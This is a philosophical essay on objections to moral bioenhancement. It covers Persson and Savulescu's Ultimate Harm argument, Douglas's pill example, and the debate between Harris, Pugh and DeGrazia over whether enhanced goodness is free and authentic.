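# Authenticity and freedom objections to moral bioenhancement

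## Moral bioenhancement and the case that humanity needs it

Moral bioenhancement is the use of biomedical means, such as drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection or modification, to improve people's moral motives, insight or conduct. In some experiments, a common heart drug has lowered unconscious racial bias, but even the strongest philosophical advocates of moral bioenhancement admit that suitable techniques are not close. The debate dates from 2008, when two papers in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* defended the idea. Ingmar Persson, of the University of Gothenburg, and Julian Savulescu, of Oxford, argued that humanity may not survive its own technology unless people become morally better, by biomedical means if necessary. Thomas Douglas, also of Oxford, made the much narrower claim that people may permissibly use such means on themselves. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks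 of moral enhancement*, counts more than 100 academic articles on the subject over the next ten years. Some of the critics welcome other kinds of human enhancement.

### What counts as a moral improvement

Bioethicists often define enhancement by contrast with treatment. On that view, a genetic intervention that eases muscular dystrophy is treatment, and a similar intervention to give a healthy person bigger muscles is enhancement. The American philosopher David DeGrazia drops the contrast, which depends on a disputed idea of what is normal. He counts as enhancement any deliberate intervention that aims to improve an existing capacity, select for a capacity, or create a new one. Schooling, music lessons and embryo selection all qualify. Because the definition depends on the aim, an intervention that fails is still an enhancement in his sense, even though the phrase "moral enhancement" suggests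 success.

DeGrazia distinguishes three things that a moral enhancement might improve: motivation, insight and behaviour. Motivation improves when a person comes to care more about doing right or acquires better character traits. Insight is a person's grasp, at the moment of decision, of what is right. Behaviour improves when a person does the right thing more often. Better motivation and better insight each tend to improve behaviour if the other stays fixed. For example, more insight would help a man who cares about his grieving friend but misreads what she needs, while stronger motivation would help if he knew he should visit her but didn't care enough to go.

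Most of the controversy concerns motivation. Hardly anyone thinks that understanding her duties better makes a person less free, so DeGrazia reads the objections from freedom as objections to changing motives. He treats embryo selection separately because it changes which person comes into existence, and no existing person loses any freedom.

### The argument from Ultimate Harm

Persson and Savulescu called their 2008 paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and its longer title went on to call the moral improvement of humanity urgent. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its argument in full before attacking it. In outline:

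1. Causing great harm is comparatively easy, much easier than conferring a benefit of the same size.
2. Scientific progress puts the means of harming millions within reach of small groups and even single people. Cognitive enhancement, which sharpens memory, attention or reasoning, would speed this up.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to use such weapons, a population as large as the Earth's is bound to contain some of them, unless moral enhancement reaches very widely.
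4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and is not likely to become possible soon.
5. So the progress of science is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the badness until effective means of moral enhancement exist.

The worst outcome Persson and Savulescu have in mind is what they later named Ultimate Harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nuclear weapons gave a few states the power to cause it in the middle of the last century. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), a reply to Harris, they expect biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism to give that power to many more people this century, perhaps millions.

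Persson and Savulescu explain the danger by a mismatch between human nature and modern conditions. For most of human history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their surroundings in the immediate future. Human moral psychology adapted to that life. People developed altruism and a sense of justice, but mostly towards members of their own group, and they also developed hostility to outsiders. They now live in societies of millions, with technology that affects the whole globe and the distant future. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* lists the faults that follow on this account: people are biased towards the near future, care much more about those close to them than about distant strangers, and lean towards nepotism and xenophobia. Persson and Savulescu suspect that moral improvement since Confucius,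 Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technical progress, despite moral education throughout that time.

Some of the evidence Persson and Savulescu cite weakens their case. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimates that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same proportion of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. The death rate from war fell without moral bioenhancement. Persson and Savulescu reply that a single outbreak of violence could now end all life, so a lower rate offers little comfort. This is a fair point about the stakes, but it does not refute the evidence that institutions and education can restrain an unchanged human nature.

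Persson and Savulescu's argument also requires that biomedical means can change the relevant dispositions. They cite twin studies suggesting that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. Evidence of a biological basis does not show how to adjust a disposition safely, and in 2008 they judged that treatment was possible in practice "only to a very small extent".

They concluded that if safe moral enhancements ever exist, there are "strong reasons to believe that their use should be obligatory". Their argument rests on the claim that very few malevolent people are enough to cause a catastrophe. If that is true, enhancement has to extend to everyone, and a voluntary programme would presumably miss the very people who want to kill millions. How an obligatory programme would affect the relation between a state and its citizens is a separate dispute.

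They closed the 2008 paper with the "Deplorable Word" from C. S. Lewis's children's stories, a curse that kills everyone but the speaker. They suggested that perhaps the only solution is to engineer people who can never say it, or who never want to. People who cannot say the word have lost an option, while those who never want to may have lost only a desire. Much of the dispute over freedom is about which of these losses an enhancement causes.

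### Whether the argument holds

Harris thinks it is plainly false that harming is easier than benefiting. Persson and Savulescu cited the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so fast. Harris answers with the case of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on flight 253 to Detroit in December 2009, who jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb and probably saved all 290 people on board. Raising the alarm in a burning school can save as many people. Vaccination saves far more, since a campaign that ends a disease saves everyone the disease would have killed in later years.

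Persson and Savulescu reply that Harris has mistaken a claim about opportunity for a claim about speed. Any driver could plough into a crowd on any day, but almost nobody is ever in a position to save as many people, because that takes a threat to many lives and a chance to stop it. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the campaign that eradicated it took ten years and had to cover every country. By their rough calculation, someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people much sooner. More generally, they argue that a life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, whereas supplying one does not secure the rest. So someone could make worthwhile life impossible for ever, but nobody could guarantee it for ever.

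They have the stronger argument on this point. Harris himself writes that "There is no such thing as *ensuring* safety", which restates their asymmetry. But the asymmetry holds between single acts. Whether faster science is good or bad on balance depends on the sum of its effects, weighted by likelihood, and comparing one killer with one rescuer does not determine that sum.

The claim about a malevolent few is harder to defend. Harris points out that catastrophe may come from incompetence, and borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu can accept this, because they claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient. Harris's other objection is stronger. Persson and Savulescu themselves hold that one or two malevolent people are enough to cause catastrophe, and that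 enhancement would reduce malevolence rather than eliminate it, so a programme that reached all of humanity could still leave the danger in place.

Persson and Savulescu can fall back on the claim that fewer would-be mass murderers means a lower chance of catastrophe. This is plausible and enough to justify research, but it gives much weaker support to compulsory enhancement. Once the aim is to lower a risk, enhancement has to be compared with every other way of lowering it. They mention some of these themselves, noting that laws and security measures keep pilots, doctors and chefs from harming the hundreds of people whose lives depend on them.

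The evolutionary story also fits this part of the argument badly. It explains common failings such as partiality and short-term thinking, but not the rare person who wants to release a plague. A mild, universal increase in altruism might reduce those failings but do nothing to stop that person. It might not even reduce the failings. Fabiano, who is generally a supporter, warns that a drug that makes individuals more cooperative could also make them more parochial, and so set groups against each other.

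Persson and Savulescu's later work pays more attention to the failings of large numbers of people. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* presents their case as covering dangers that grow out of apathy, such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and the spread of diseases from animals, as well as weapons built to destroy. Their argument is stronger for the dangers that grow out of apathy. Climate change arises from the conduct of very large numbers of people, and a modest shift in most people's concern could matter even if it missed a few.

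### Whether cognitive progress has to come first

Persson and Savulescu admit that making people more just or altruistic through drugs, surgery or genetic change will require much more research. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton uses this admission against them, calling their position "damned if you do, damned if you don't". She argues that if science continues, the malevolent minority will gain new weapons, but if it stops, the moral enhancement that was supposed to save humanity will never be developed.

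She also thinks that they undervalue what science brings. They had compared speeding up science to entering a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which they thought would be almost crazy. The gain looks small only to people whose lives are already good. Those who live with disease, crop failure or a changing climate stand to gain a great deal. Refusing to enhance cognition also risks ruin, since dealing with global warming might take cleverer scientists and economists. Harris adds that delay does harm, because people die each day of causes that faster discovery would have prevented.

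Persson and Savulescu, in reply to Fenton, defended giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. But if slower science leaves humanity slightly more exposed to a pandemic or to runaway warming, that slight risk deserves the same special weight as the risk of a stolen weapon.

Persson and Savulescu replied that Harris had misread them. They had called scientific progress worse in *one respect*, not worse overall, and they had no wish to halt research that moral enhancement depends on. They proposed pursuing both faster science and moral bioenhancement, with some of the science directed towards the latter. This is sensible, though Harris's reading was not unreasonable. Fenton quotes a sentence from their 2008 paper in which they write that it "will be bad for us" that scientific knowledge keeps growing, even by traditional means. Persson and Savulescu have since moved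 further in that direction. They speculate that technological development became worse all things considered about half a century ago, when it first gave people the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose getting out of the circle in stages. Researchers who work on moral enhancement would get cognitive enhancers first, under regulation. Once they have produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone who first accepts it may have cognitive enhancement too. The plan requires regulators to keep a useful drug within a small profession for years, which would be difficult. *The current debate* proposes another way out, a combined treatment called integrated neuroenhancement.

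Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, think the dispute wrongly separates cognitive enhancement from moral enhancement. They argue that enhancing someone's cognition means aiming at her cognitive flourishing, which takes more than a store of facts. They imagine Derek, who has memorised so many sports statistics that he can no longer manage his friendships or his daily decisions. Derek lacks wisdom, which is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, since most writers on the subject hold that a wise person cannot be wicked. Altruism and justice, in turn, involve emotions such as gratitude and anger, and on a widely held view an emotion is, or at least contains, a judgement. To be angry with someone is in part to judge that he has wronged you. So no one can improve the moral emotions without also affecting cognition.

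The second half of this argument is persuasive, but the first half works only by defining cognitive enhancement to include wisdom. The pills and implants that worry Persson and Savulescu would improve memory and concentration, which would not make a bomb-maker wiser. This objection doesn't undermine Carter and Gordon's practical advice, which is to ask which trait each enhancement changes, whether people will treat each other better or worse as a result, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely, instead of asking whether it is "moral" or "cognitive".

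In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu accept that moral bioenhancement will take time, "quite possibly too much time", and say they would be content with cognitive means if those were enough. They doubt this because a weak-willed person can know what is right and still not do it, and more knowledge will not cure her. Their example is hormonal treatment for paedophiles, which lowers the risk of offences more than any form of cognitive enhancement could. Harris (2016) reports in *Moral Blindness* that Persson and Savulescu now distinguish an enhancement that *ensures* moral improvement from one that merely makes people more strongly motivated to be moral, a distinction that their 2008 paper did not bring out. The milder version is easier to reconcile with freedom but, for the same reason, less able to guarantee safety from the few people who would do serious harm.

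### Douglas and the permissibility of a single pill

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, seeks a single counterexample to the view that biomedical enhancement would be wrong even if it were possible and legal. People often hold this view because enhancement would give some people an advantage over others. An enhancement that improves a person's motives is a good candidate for a counterexample because other people generally gain from it. This argument does not rely on premises about weapons or evolution.

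On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one may reasonably expect to leave her with better future motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. The definition covers motives, not deeds, and it compares whole sets of motives, so one motive may get worse if the rest improve enough.

Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, with some favouring correct reasoning and others sympathy. Douglas avoids this disagreement by looking for emotions that are bad on any plausible view or that interfere with whatever motives are good. He calls these counter-moral emotions and gives two examples, a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Racial aversion can bias a person trying to weigh two claims fairly, and it can also prevent sympathy. Aggression is sometimes useful, for instance when one sees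 an attack in the street, so Douglas claims only that reducing such emotions would be an improvement for some people in some circumstances.

Douglas then describes Smith, who can take a pill that can be expected to give him better motives. Without it, some of his motives will be bad. The pill weakens an emotion and has no side effects. Smith is free to refuse it, and if he takes it, he will do so for the best possible reasons. Douglas argues that it is probably permissible for Smith to take the pill. He compares Smith with Jones, who can get the same result by reflecting on her bad emotions and striving against them. Everyone would agree that Jones has a reason to do so, and the features that give her that reason seem to be present in Smith's case too.

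Douglas's assumptions rule out bad reactions to the pill, pressure from an employer or a court, and the chance that the pill dulls something valuable, which are most of what a sensible person would worry about. Such assumptions are legitimate in a counterexample, but they mean that his conclusion does not show that taking any real pill is permissible. Harris mainly criticises the case as unrealistic. He says that racial hatred, unlike a fear of spiders, rests on false beliefs that argument and education can correct. He also holds that strong aversions are part of morality. Someone who felt none towards a person who had tortured her family would be missing something, and Harris doubts that any drug could spare that aversion while removing the bad ones. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) responds that such points show at most that this kind of enhancement is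 sometimes impermissible, which he never denied. He concedes, however, that the worry about moral decline might become a more troubling objection with more argument.

The difference between the two proposals matters for everything critics say about freedom. Persson and Savulescu's proposal requires a treatment strong enough to change dangerous people and a state willing to give it to everyone. Douglas's involves one man who freely chooses to treat his own bad temper. One can consistently accept Douglas's proposal and be appalled by Persson and Savulescu's.

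### Improvement by whose standard

Any public programme of moral enhancement needs an account of what makes someone a better person, and citizens disagree about this. Conservatives may value self-reliance and loyalty to their own community, while progressives may value compassion and impartial concern. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow makes a version of this objection to Savulescu and Persson. He argues that calling a drug a "moral enhancement" because it produces agreeable feelings or behaviour presupposes a particular view of what acting morally is, and that alcohol and ecstasy would also qualify by that standard.

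DeGrazia answers that public policy should target only what every reasonable moral view recognises as a defect. Public schools and the criminal law already work somewhat like this. Schools teach civility, and the law punishes theft and rape but not failure to give to charity. His list of defects includes antisocial personality disorder, delight in cruelty, narcissists' defective empathy, prejudice against outsiders, weakness of will and impulsive violence. Socialists, libertarians and moral conservatives can all accept this list. He would let parents and competent adults go further and choose enhancements that fit their own reasonable outlook, much as parents now pass on their values.

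The method works well for cruelty but much less well for traits further down the list. DeGrazia admits that he cannot easily define "reasonable" without begging the question. One of the defects he treats as agreed is a failure to see how affluent people benefit from the legacies of colonialism, but plenty of reasonable conservatives would dispute that. People who agree that a trait is a defect may also disagree about how much of it to remove and how much harm to other traits is acceptable.

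Persson and Savulescu accept that strengthening altruism and justice would weaken family ties to the extent that these produce favouritism, and they do not regard this as a loss. But DeGrazia counts strong partiality to one's own among the reasonable views. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* proposes a stricter minimum, under which an enhancement must make a person more likely to consider someone else's welfare without making her less likely to do so in any other situation or towards anyone else. A drug that reduced her concern for her cousins to make her fairer to strangers would fail this test, as would the cooperation drug that makes people parochial. The enhancements that all reasonable people could accept are therefore likely to be narrower than those the argument from Ultimate Harm calls for.

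### Freedom, and three different complaints

Agreement on the standard would not settle whether an enhanced person acts freely, because philosophers disagree about what freedom is. Suppose a woman turns down cake because she wants to stay healthy. If determinism is true, earlier causes, including her genes, upbringing and brain state, settle every event, including this choice. Compatibilists think she can still have chosen freely, since she did what she wanted, nobody kept the cake from her and no eating disorder drove her. Incompatibilists think a choice settled by earlier causes cannot be free. Some of them conclude that nobody is ever free. Others believe that people are free because nothing determines some of their choices, and their critics ask what makes an undetermined choice the woman's own and not an accident. Compatibilists see a moral pill as one of many causes behind a choice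 and ask whether it is the wrong kind, while incompatibilists ask whether the choice is still open after she takes the pill.

Objections to enhanced goodness often conflate three complaints. The first is that such goodness is unfree. Harris makes this complaint when he says that virtue disappears without the "freedom to fall", the freedom to choose to do wrong. The second is that the goodness is not the person's own, because her kindness came from a laboratory and not from her character or history. The third is that someone with power over her imposed it.

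Each of these objections can hold without the others. Douglas's Smith takes his pill by choice, so nobody has imposed anything on him, but one may still wonder whether his new patience is really his. A child whose parents selected her as an embryo for a gene linked with altruism has lost no freedom she ever had, and the disposition is as native to her as her eye colour. If something has gone wrong, it lies in what her parents had the power to decide. A government could force a citizen to take a drug that leaves all her choices open and strengthens only the motives she already prizes. She would have a complaint against the government even if she had none about who she had become.

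## Whether being good requires the freedom to do wrong

In *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's poem about the fall of Adam and Eve, God explains why he made creatures who could disobey him. He gave them the strength to resist temptation and left them free to give in to it. Harris adapts the phrase "freedom to fall" from this speech and uses it to state a prominent objection to moral bioenhancement. He presents the objection largely through literary quotation, but its steps are simple:

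1. A person is virtuous only if she chooses the good.
2. She can choose the good only if she is also able to choose evil.
3. Moral bioenhancement takes away her ability to choose evil.
4. So moral bioenhancement takes away virtue.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Harris supports the first two with the remark that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." A cashier without a key to the till deserves no credit for leaving the money alone. Harris also says that freedom fills the whole space between knowing the good and doing it, where people fail through weakness of will. On his view, a drug that reliably made people do what they know is good would prevent these failures but also remove their freedom.

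The third premise is too strong, because a drug that weakens racial aversion leaves its user able to lie, steal and neglect her children. DeGrazia reads the objection as the weaker claim that enhancement would remove some significant measure of freedom, and some virtue with it. Diéguez and Véliz (2017), in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, attribute the same wording to Harris, in a 2014 reply to DeGrazia. This weaker objection is easier to believe, but it does not imply that an enhanced person has no virtue. At most, it implies that she lacks virtue in the part of her life that the drug affects, and Harris would have to show that this loss outweighs the harm the drug prevents.

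### Doing wrong and choosing wrong

Harris uses "freedom to fall" to mean both freedom of action and freedom of choice. Jonathan Pugh distinguishes the two in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, where freedom of action is the freedom to perform a particular act and freedom of choice is the freedom to decide which acts to perform. Harris means freedom of action when he criticises Douglas for wanting to make unacceptable things "undoable", and freedom of choice when he praises the joy of choosing. Elsewhere he says that autonomy requires both the possibility of falling and the freedom to choose to fall.

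Pugh illustrates the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent young man, undergoes an extreme aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, whenever he begins to intend to hurt someone, he feels so sick that he cannot go through with it. The prison chaplain in the novel says that Alex has lost the ability to choose. Pugh thinks the chaplain is mistaken, because Alex still wants to hurt people and is only prevented from doing so. Pugh then imagines a revised technique that would affect Alex's freedom of choice by changing his emotions so that he never decides to hurt anyone.

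The distinction matters because the original technique leaves Alex's motives as bad as before, so it is not a moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, which requires better motives. Harris's objection applies to the drugs Douglas has in mind if he is defending freedom of choice, but not if he is defending only freedom of action. If he is defending freedom of choice, he has to show that changing what a person wants takes away her ability to choose. Diéguez and Véliz read him as defending freedom of choice because, they argue, a drug that acts on someone's inclinations puts no external obstacle between her and the deed.

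Pugh doubts that the two freedoms are completely separate. A man who cannot form the desire to hit anyone will never use his freedom to do so, and in that sense the revised technique also makes violence impossible for him. What people believe they can do also affects what they decide to do. Someone who knows that violence will make him sick may eventually stop considering it, which may be why so many readers agree with the chaplain.

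### Why the freedom to fall would matter

Pugh finds a second ambiguity in what Harris says about the value of this freedom. Harris holds that virtue and moral responsibility depend on it. But when Persson and Savulescu took him to mean that people who lack it deserve no praise for their good deeds, he protested that "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty" and that he was not discussing the state of anyone's soul. This is puzzling because virtue seems to be a state of the soul, and people usually think that someone responsible for a good deed deserves praise for it.

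Pugh resolves the puzzle by drawing on Aristotle, though he does not claim that his reading is exactly what Harris had in mind. According to Aristotle, people acquire a virtuous character by habit, but the highest human good, *eudaimonia* or flourishing, consists in a life of virtuous activity. A generous man who never gets the chance to give has the character without the activity. Aristotle thought that good character deserves praise because it makes a person likely to act nobly, while flourishing, as the best thing there is, deserves honour instead. So if Harris worries that enhancement would put flourishing out of reach, he can consistently say that virtue is at stake and that he is not talking about praise.

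Pugh connects flourishing with the freedom to fall by relying on Harris's view that decisions are "morally and practically barren" if nothing can come of them. Pugh takes this to mean that people are morally responsible only if their choices make a difference to what happens. On this reading, Harris can explain why he opposes the God Machine, Savulescu and Persson's imagined computer that reads every mind and blocks only decisions to commit grave wrongs. The machine would prevent any murder, so a citizen who decides against murder makes no difference to whether her enemy lives, even if the machine never interferes with her.

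Pugh doubts that this version of the argument succeeds either. Some philosophers who believe that responsibility requires alternatives would say the citizen only needs to control whether the good outcome is her own doing or the machine's. Others, such as John Martin Fischer, think she needs no alternatives at all, as long as her action comes from her own capacity to respond to reasons. Flourishing also depends on friends, health and other goods that wrongdoers can destroy, so preventing serious wrongs might protect more flourishing than it takes away. And utilitarians who measure well-being by pleasure or satisfied desires have little reason to accept Aristotle's account of the good life.

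The Aristotelian reading also applies much less well to a drug than to the God Machine. Suppose a pill makes Ann more sympathetic, and she visits a sick neighbour. If she had decided to stay at home, nothing would have made her go, so her decision makes the kind of difference that Harris, on this reading, requires for responsibility. The reading that best explains his objection to the God Machine therefore gives him little basis for objecting to the treatments that Douglas and DeGrazia defend.

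Aristotle's account of virtue also creates a problem for Harris. As Diéguez and Véliz point out, Aristotle's virtuous person knows what is right and does it without inner conflict, never even considering the evil options. If this person is the model of virtue, then virtue does not require that wrongdoing remain a serious possibility. An Aristotelian could still object that Ann got her sympathy from a pill and not from practice, but that objection is about how she acquired her character and does not show that she needs to be free to do wrong.

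### Whether a good person must be able to act badly

Harris's second premise is close to the principle of alternative possibilities, the claim that a person acts freely or responsibly only if she could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle in 1969 with cases in which a hidden mechanism would have forced a person's choice but never had to, because she made that choice on her own. Harris defends the principle in *How to Be Good* by appealing to the maxim that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. He thinks that anyone who gives up the principle must give up the maxim too.

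In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) had to reconstruct his reasoning to make it valid. In their version, the maxim can hold only if determinism is false, in which case people can do otherwise than they do. The maxim therefore implies the principle, so anyone who denies the principle must also deny the maxim.

Persson and Savulescu reply that only an incompatibilist can accept Harris's starting point, whereas Harris has said that some version of compatibilism is probably right. A compatibilist can take "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had decided to. Persson and Savulescu also think the maxim that "ought" implies "can" supports less than Harris needs. If I ought to keep a promise, I must be able to keep it, but it doesn't follow that I must be able to break it. They are right about this, because the maxim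 rules out impossible demands, and a demand that someone is certain to meet is not impossible.

The conditional meaning of "could have done otherwise" creates a further problem for Harris. After taking her pill, Ann would still have stayed at home if she had decided to, so she could have done otherwise in the compatibilist sense. The same is true of anyone whose drug changes her motives but not her physical abilities. Harris can answer that the drug made it impossible for Ann to *decide* to stay at home, but then he has to explain why that kind of impossibility is incompatible with freedom.

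DeGrazia argues that a person can often act freely and well while being unable to do wrong. He reports that he is psychologically incapable of stabbing or shooting a person he believes to be innocent and harmless. This inability comes from his settled values rather than squeamishness, since he could probably stab a man who was trying to kill someone he loves if no less violent means would stop him. He refrains freely although he cannot do otherwise, and nobody thinks less of his restraint for that reason. The same may be true of some acts of help, where a decent person could not bring herself to walk past.

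Harris could reply that DeGrazia became this sort of person through earlier choices that might have gone differently, and that his restraint is free now because those choices were free. This may be true of someone who has struggled with a violent temper, but few people remember choosing not to be murderers. Most absorbed the prohibition as small children, before they could weigh it, yet their restraint seems just as free. DeGrazia's example therefore shows that a person can act freely while a particular wrong is unthinkable for her. It leaves open whether it matters how the wrong became unthinkable, since in his case the cause was an ordinary upbringing and a life he recognises as his own.

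### Naturally kind people

Even if the second premise is true, the third premise may be wrong about moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu point out that people who are morally good and always try to do what they think right are not necessarily less free than those who sometimes fail to. Some people are kind by temperament. If a drug gave an unkind man sympathy as strong as theirs, he would be in the same condition as they are, and it is hard to see why he would be less free.

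Persson and Savulescu give the argument a biological form by comparing the sexes. They believe that women on average have a greater capacity for sympathy than men and are less aggressive, and that this difference is partly biological. They argue that this doesn't make women less free than men, so a treatment that made men in general more like women in this respect wouldn't make men less free either. Harris came to accept much of this. In *How to Be Good* he discusses a "radical feminization of men" as a route to moral improvement, and he agrees that there is no reason to think women less free. Persson and Savulescu reply, with some exasperation, that feminizing men in this way is moral bioenhancement and that they had already used the example.

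The claim about women is a generalisation about averages, and anyone who doubts it can compare two brothers instead, one warm and the other cold. The argument requires only that some people are naturally more sympathetic than others and no less free. It also works whichever way one understands the ability to do wrong. If warm people are still able to be cruel, then a drug that only makes someone equally warm leaves that ability in place, and the third premise is false. If warm people are unable to be cruel, they are virtuous without that ability, and the second premise is false.

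Harris can avoid this problem only by denying that the treated man and the naturally warm man are in the same condition, and the only clear difference between them is where their warmth came from. Pugh notes that a critic can consistently say that women are no less free for being more altruistic, and still say that interfering with men to make them more altruistic would violate their freedom. But a critic who says this can no longer base the objection on the freedom to fall, because the treated man and the naturally warm man are equally able or unable to do wrong.

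### DeGrazia on two accounts of freedom

DeGrazia argues that moral bioenhancement poses no general threat to freedom on either of two leading accounts of what freedom is. On one account, a free agent is an "unmoved mover", who makes things happen without being caused to do so. If a hungry woman who is free in this sense fasts so that a hungrier person can have the only food, nothing causes her decision, including any wish to look admirable or live up to an ideal. Her belief that the other person is hungrier is a reason for her decision but not a cause of it. DeGrazia sets aside the usual doubt about whether such a choice would be hers or an accident. He argues that if free choices lie outside the order of causes, moral bioenhancement cannot affect them, because it works through causes.

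The other account is compatibilism, which holds that acting freely is roughly doing what one wants without being compelled. A moral enhancement might strengthen someone's will, calm her violent impulses, or make her fairer or more altruistic. DeGrazia assumes that it does this without paralysing her or moving her limbs, so she still acts intentionally. The enhancement is then one of many influences on her. People always act under influences, so if influence alone destroyed freedom, no one would ever act freely.

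He imagines meeting someone who needs help when helping is inconvenient but refusing would be wrong. An enhancement has made him more inclined to help, and he helps because he wants to or thinks he ought to, without being forced. He compares the enhancement to the caffeine in his tea, which does not take away his credit for the paper he is writing. He exercises his agency when he drinks the tea to think and write better, and also when he seeks out the enhancement.

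The comparison with tea is less apt than it looks. Caffeine makes DeGrazia more alert without favouring one conclusion over another. A drug for self-control would be similar, because it would help a person carry out whatever she had decided. But a drug that increases sympathy would push her towards particular decisions. It is more like a tea that made philosophers more inclined to agree with DeGrazia. They would still be writing what they believed, without being forced, but a reader would want to know whether DeGrazia's arguments or the tea had persuaded them.

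DeGrazia has a more exact test, which he developed in earlier work. A person performs an intentional action autonomously, on his account, if three conditions hold:

1. She does it because she prefers to do it.
2. She has this preference because she identifies with it and prefers to have it, at least in the sense that she is disposed to endorse it.
3. This identification has not resulted primarily from influences that she would, on careful reflection, consider alienating.

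An addict who takes a drug while wishing she had no desire for it satisfies the first condition but not the second. The third condition excludes people who endorse their motives only because of something they would object to if they thought it through. For example, a woman who wholeheartedly identifies with her devotion to her employer might well repudiate it if she discovered that a hypnotist had instilled it. The helper in DeGrazia's example of inconvenient help meets all three conditions because he prefers to help, is glad to have that preference, and welcomed the influence that strengthened it.

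He extends the test to people whose parents chose the enhancement for them. He argues that they have no special reason to find it alienating, because it helps them act as they should without forcing them. He admits that alienation is more likely for them than for consenting adults, but thinks it is no more likely than with many ordinary ways parents impose morality on their children. That depends on how far the parents go. A grown daughter may be grateful that her parents made her less cruel but still resent that they made her so accommodating that she finds it hard to refuse anyone.

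The third condition depends on the person's own judgement. Pugh calls such conditions subjective, because a desire with a strange history still counts as authentic if, on reflection, she would not mind that history. Some philosophers prefer an objective condition, on which a desire is inauthentic if it arose in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind, whether she minds or not. They worry about brainwashing so thorough that the victim approves of it. DeGrazia's condition faces a similar problem, since a treatment could make her approve of it by altering the judgement she reflects with.

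Even the objective condition allows many of the cases DeGrazia defends. Pugh notes that valid consent can count as a way of controlling one's future mental states. A woman who asks for a drug to make her more patient has chosen to become more patient, so her later patience may be authentic under either kind of condition. DeGrazia's example is of this kind, so it is strong evidence about people who choose enhancement but much weaker evidence about people who do not.

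### Whether a drug could limit an uncaused will

DeGrazia dismisses the unmoved mover in a few sentences, but his argument proves too much. If causes could never reduce the freedom of an uncaused will, then alcohol, brainwashing and brain damage could not reduce it either. Believers in uncaused choice do not accept that, and need not. DeGrazia himself describes the free agent as someone who can *sometimes* act independently of the causes that bear on her, which allows that causes may determine when she can.

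Even an uncaused will needs options to choose between. The hungry woman can decide to fast only if it occurs to her that someone else is hungrier, and she can hesitate only if she also wants the food. Ordinary causes supply those thoughts and desires. A drug that kept a man from ever thinking of revenge would remove one of his options without affecting his will. Pugh similarly observes that people can use their freedom to act only if they can first form the desire to act.

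For a believer in uncaused choice, then, a drug threatens freedom only if it closes an option, not if it just makes the option less attractive. A man with a bad temper might have a three in ten chance of hitting someone who insults him, and a one in twenty chance after treatment. He can still do it. If the lower chance made him less free, then anyone with a mild temper would be less free than this man was before treatment, which the comparison with naturally kind people rules out. If the chance fell to zero because the treatment made the decision impossible, the believer in uncaused choice would have a real complaint, but only about that decision. DeGrazia accepts something like this, allowing that a brain implant that automatically reversed certain immoral decisions would make a person unfree with respect to them.

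This repairs his argument but makes it less general. He can claim only that a drug does not threaten an uncaused will if it merely strengthens a motive, as most of the treatments he lists do.

### Drugs and moral education

On the compatibilist side, DeGrazia compares moral bioenhancement with upbringing. He argues that if a drug made someone less free simply by making them less likely to do wrong, moral instruction and socialisation would make them less free too. Critics answer that education offers reasons, while a drug merely causes a change. DeGrazia thinks this is too simple, because traditional methods often work through psychological pressure as well as reasons, and people accept this unless the pressure is excessive. Adults who join a consciousness-raising group, for example, expect and welcome some pressure from it. He concedes that a relaxed moral education may involve little or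 no pressure, while some drugs would act directly on motives.

Douglas describes two people who improve their motives by means other than drugs or reasoning. A man who keeps betraying his partners avoids situations that arouse his unwanted desires. Another man, who feels too little sympathy for the global poor, sets his television to flash images of poverty too briefly for him to consciously see, and his sympathy grows. Both methods seem permissible, and if they are, a pill with the same effect should be too.

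Harris accepts that like cases should be treated alike, but he denies that these cases are alike. He says both men follow a conscious strategy, chosen for reasons that remain available to them, so the change comes about through their own thinking. Pugh answers that the same is true of anyone who decides to take a pill. The thinking goes into deciding to use the method, not into how the method works. If somebody else secretly adjusted the television, the viewer would have no strategy.

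Pugh also cites changes made to people's surroundings without their consent. In the 1970s a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink, after studies suggested that the colour reduced aggression, and violent confrontations reportedly fell. The argument does not depend on whether the paint caused the drop, since few people would have thought the experiment a grave assault on freedom even if it had. Prisons are an even clearer case. They remove the freedom to commit many crimes, and some countries keep people detained after their sentences end because officials think they are likely to offend again. Because Harris values both freedom of action and freedom of choice, he cannot easily accept locking people up while objecting to calming them.

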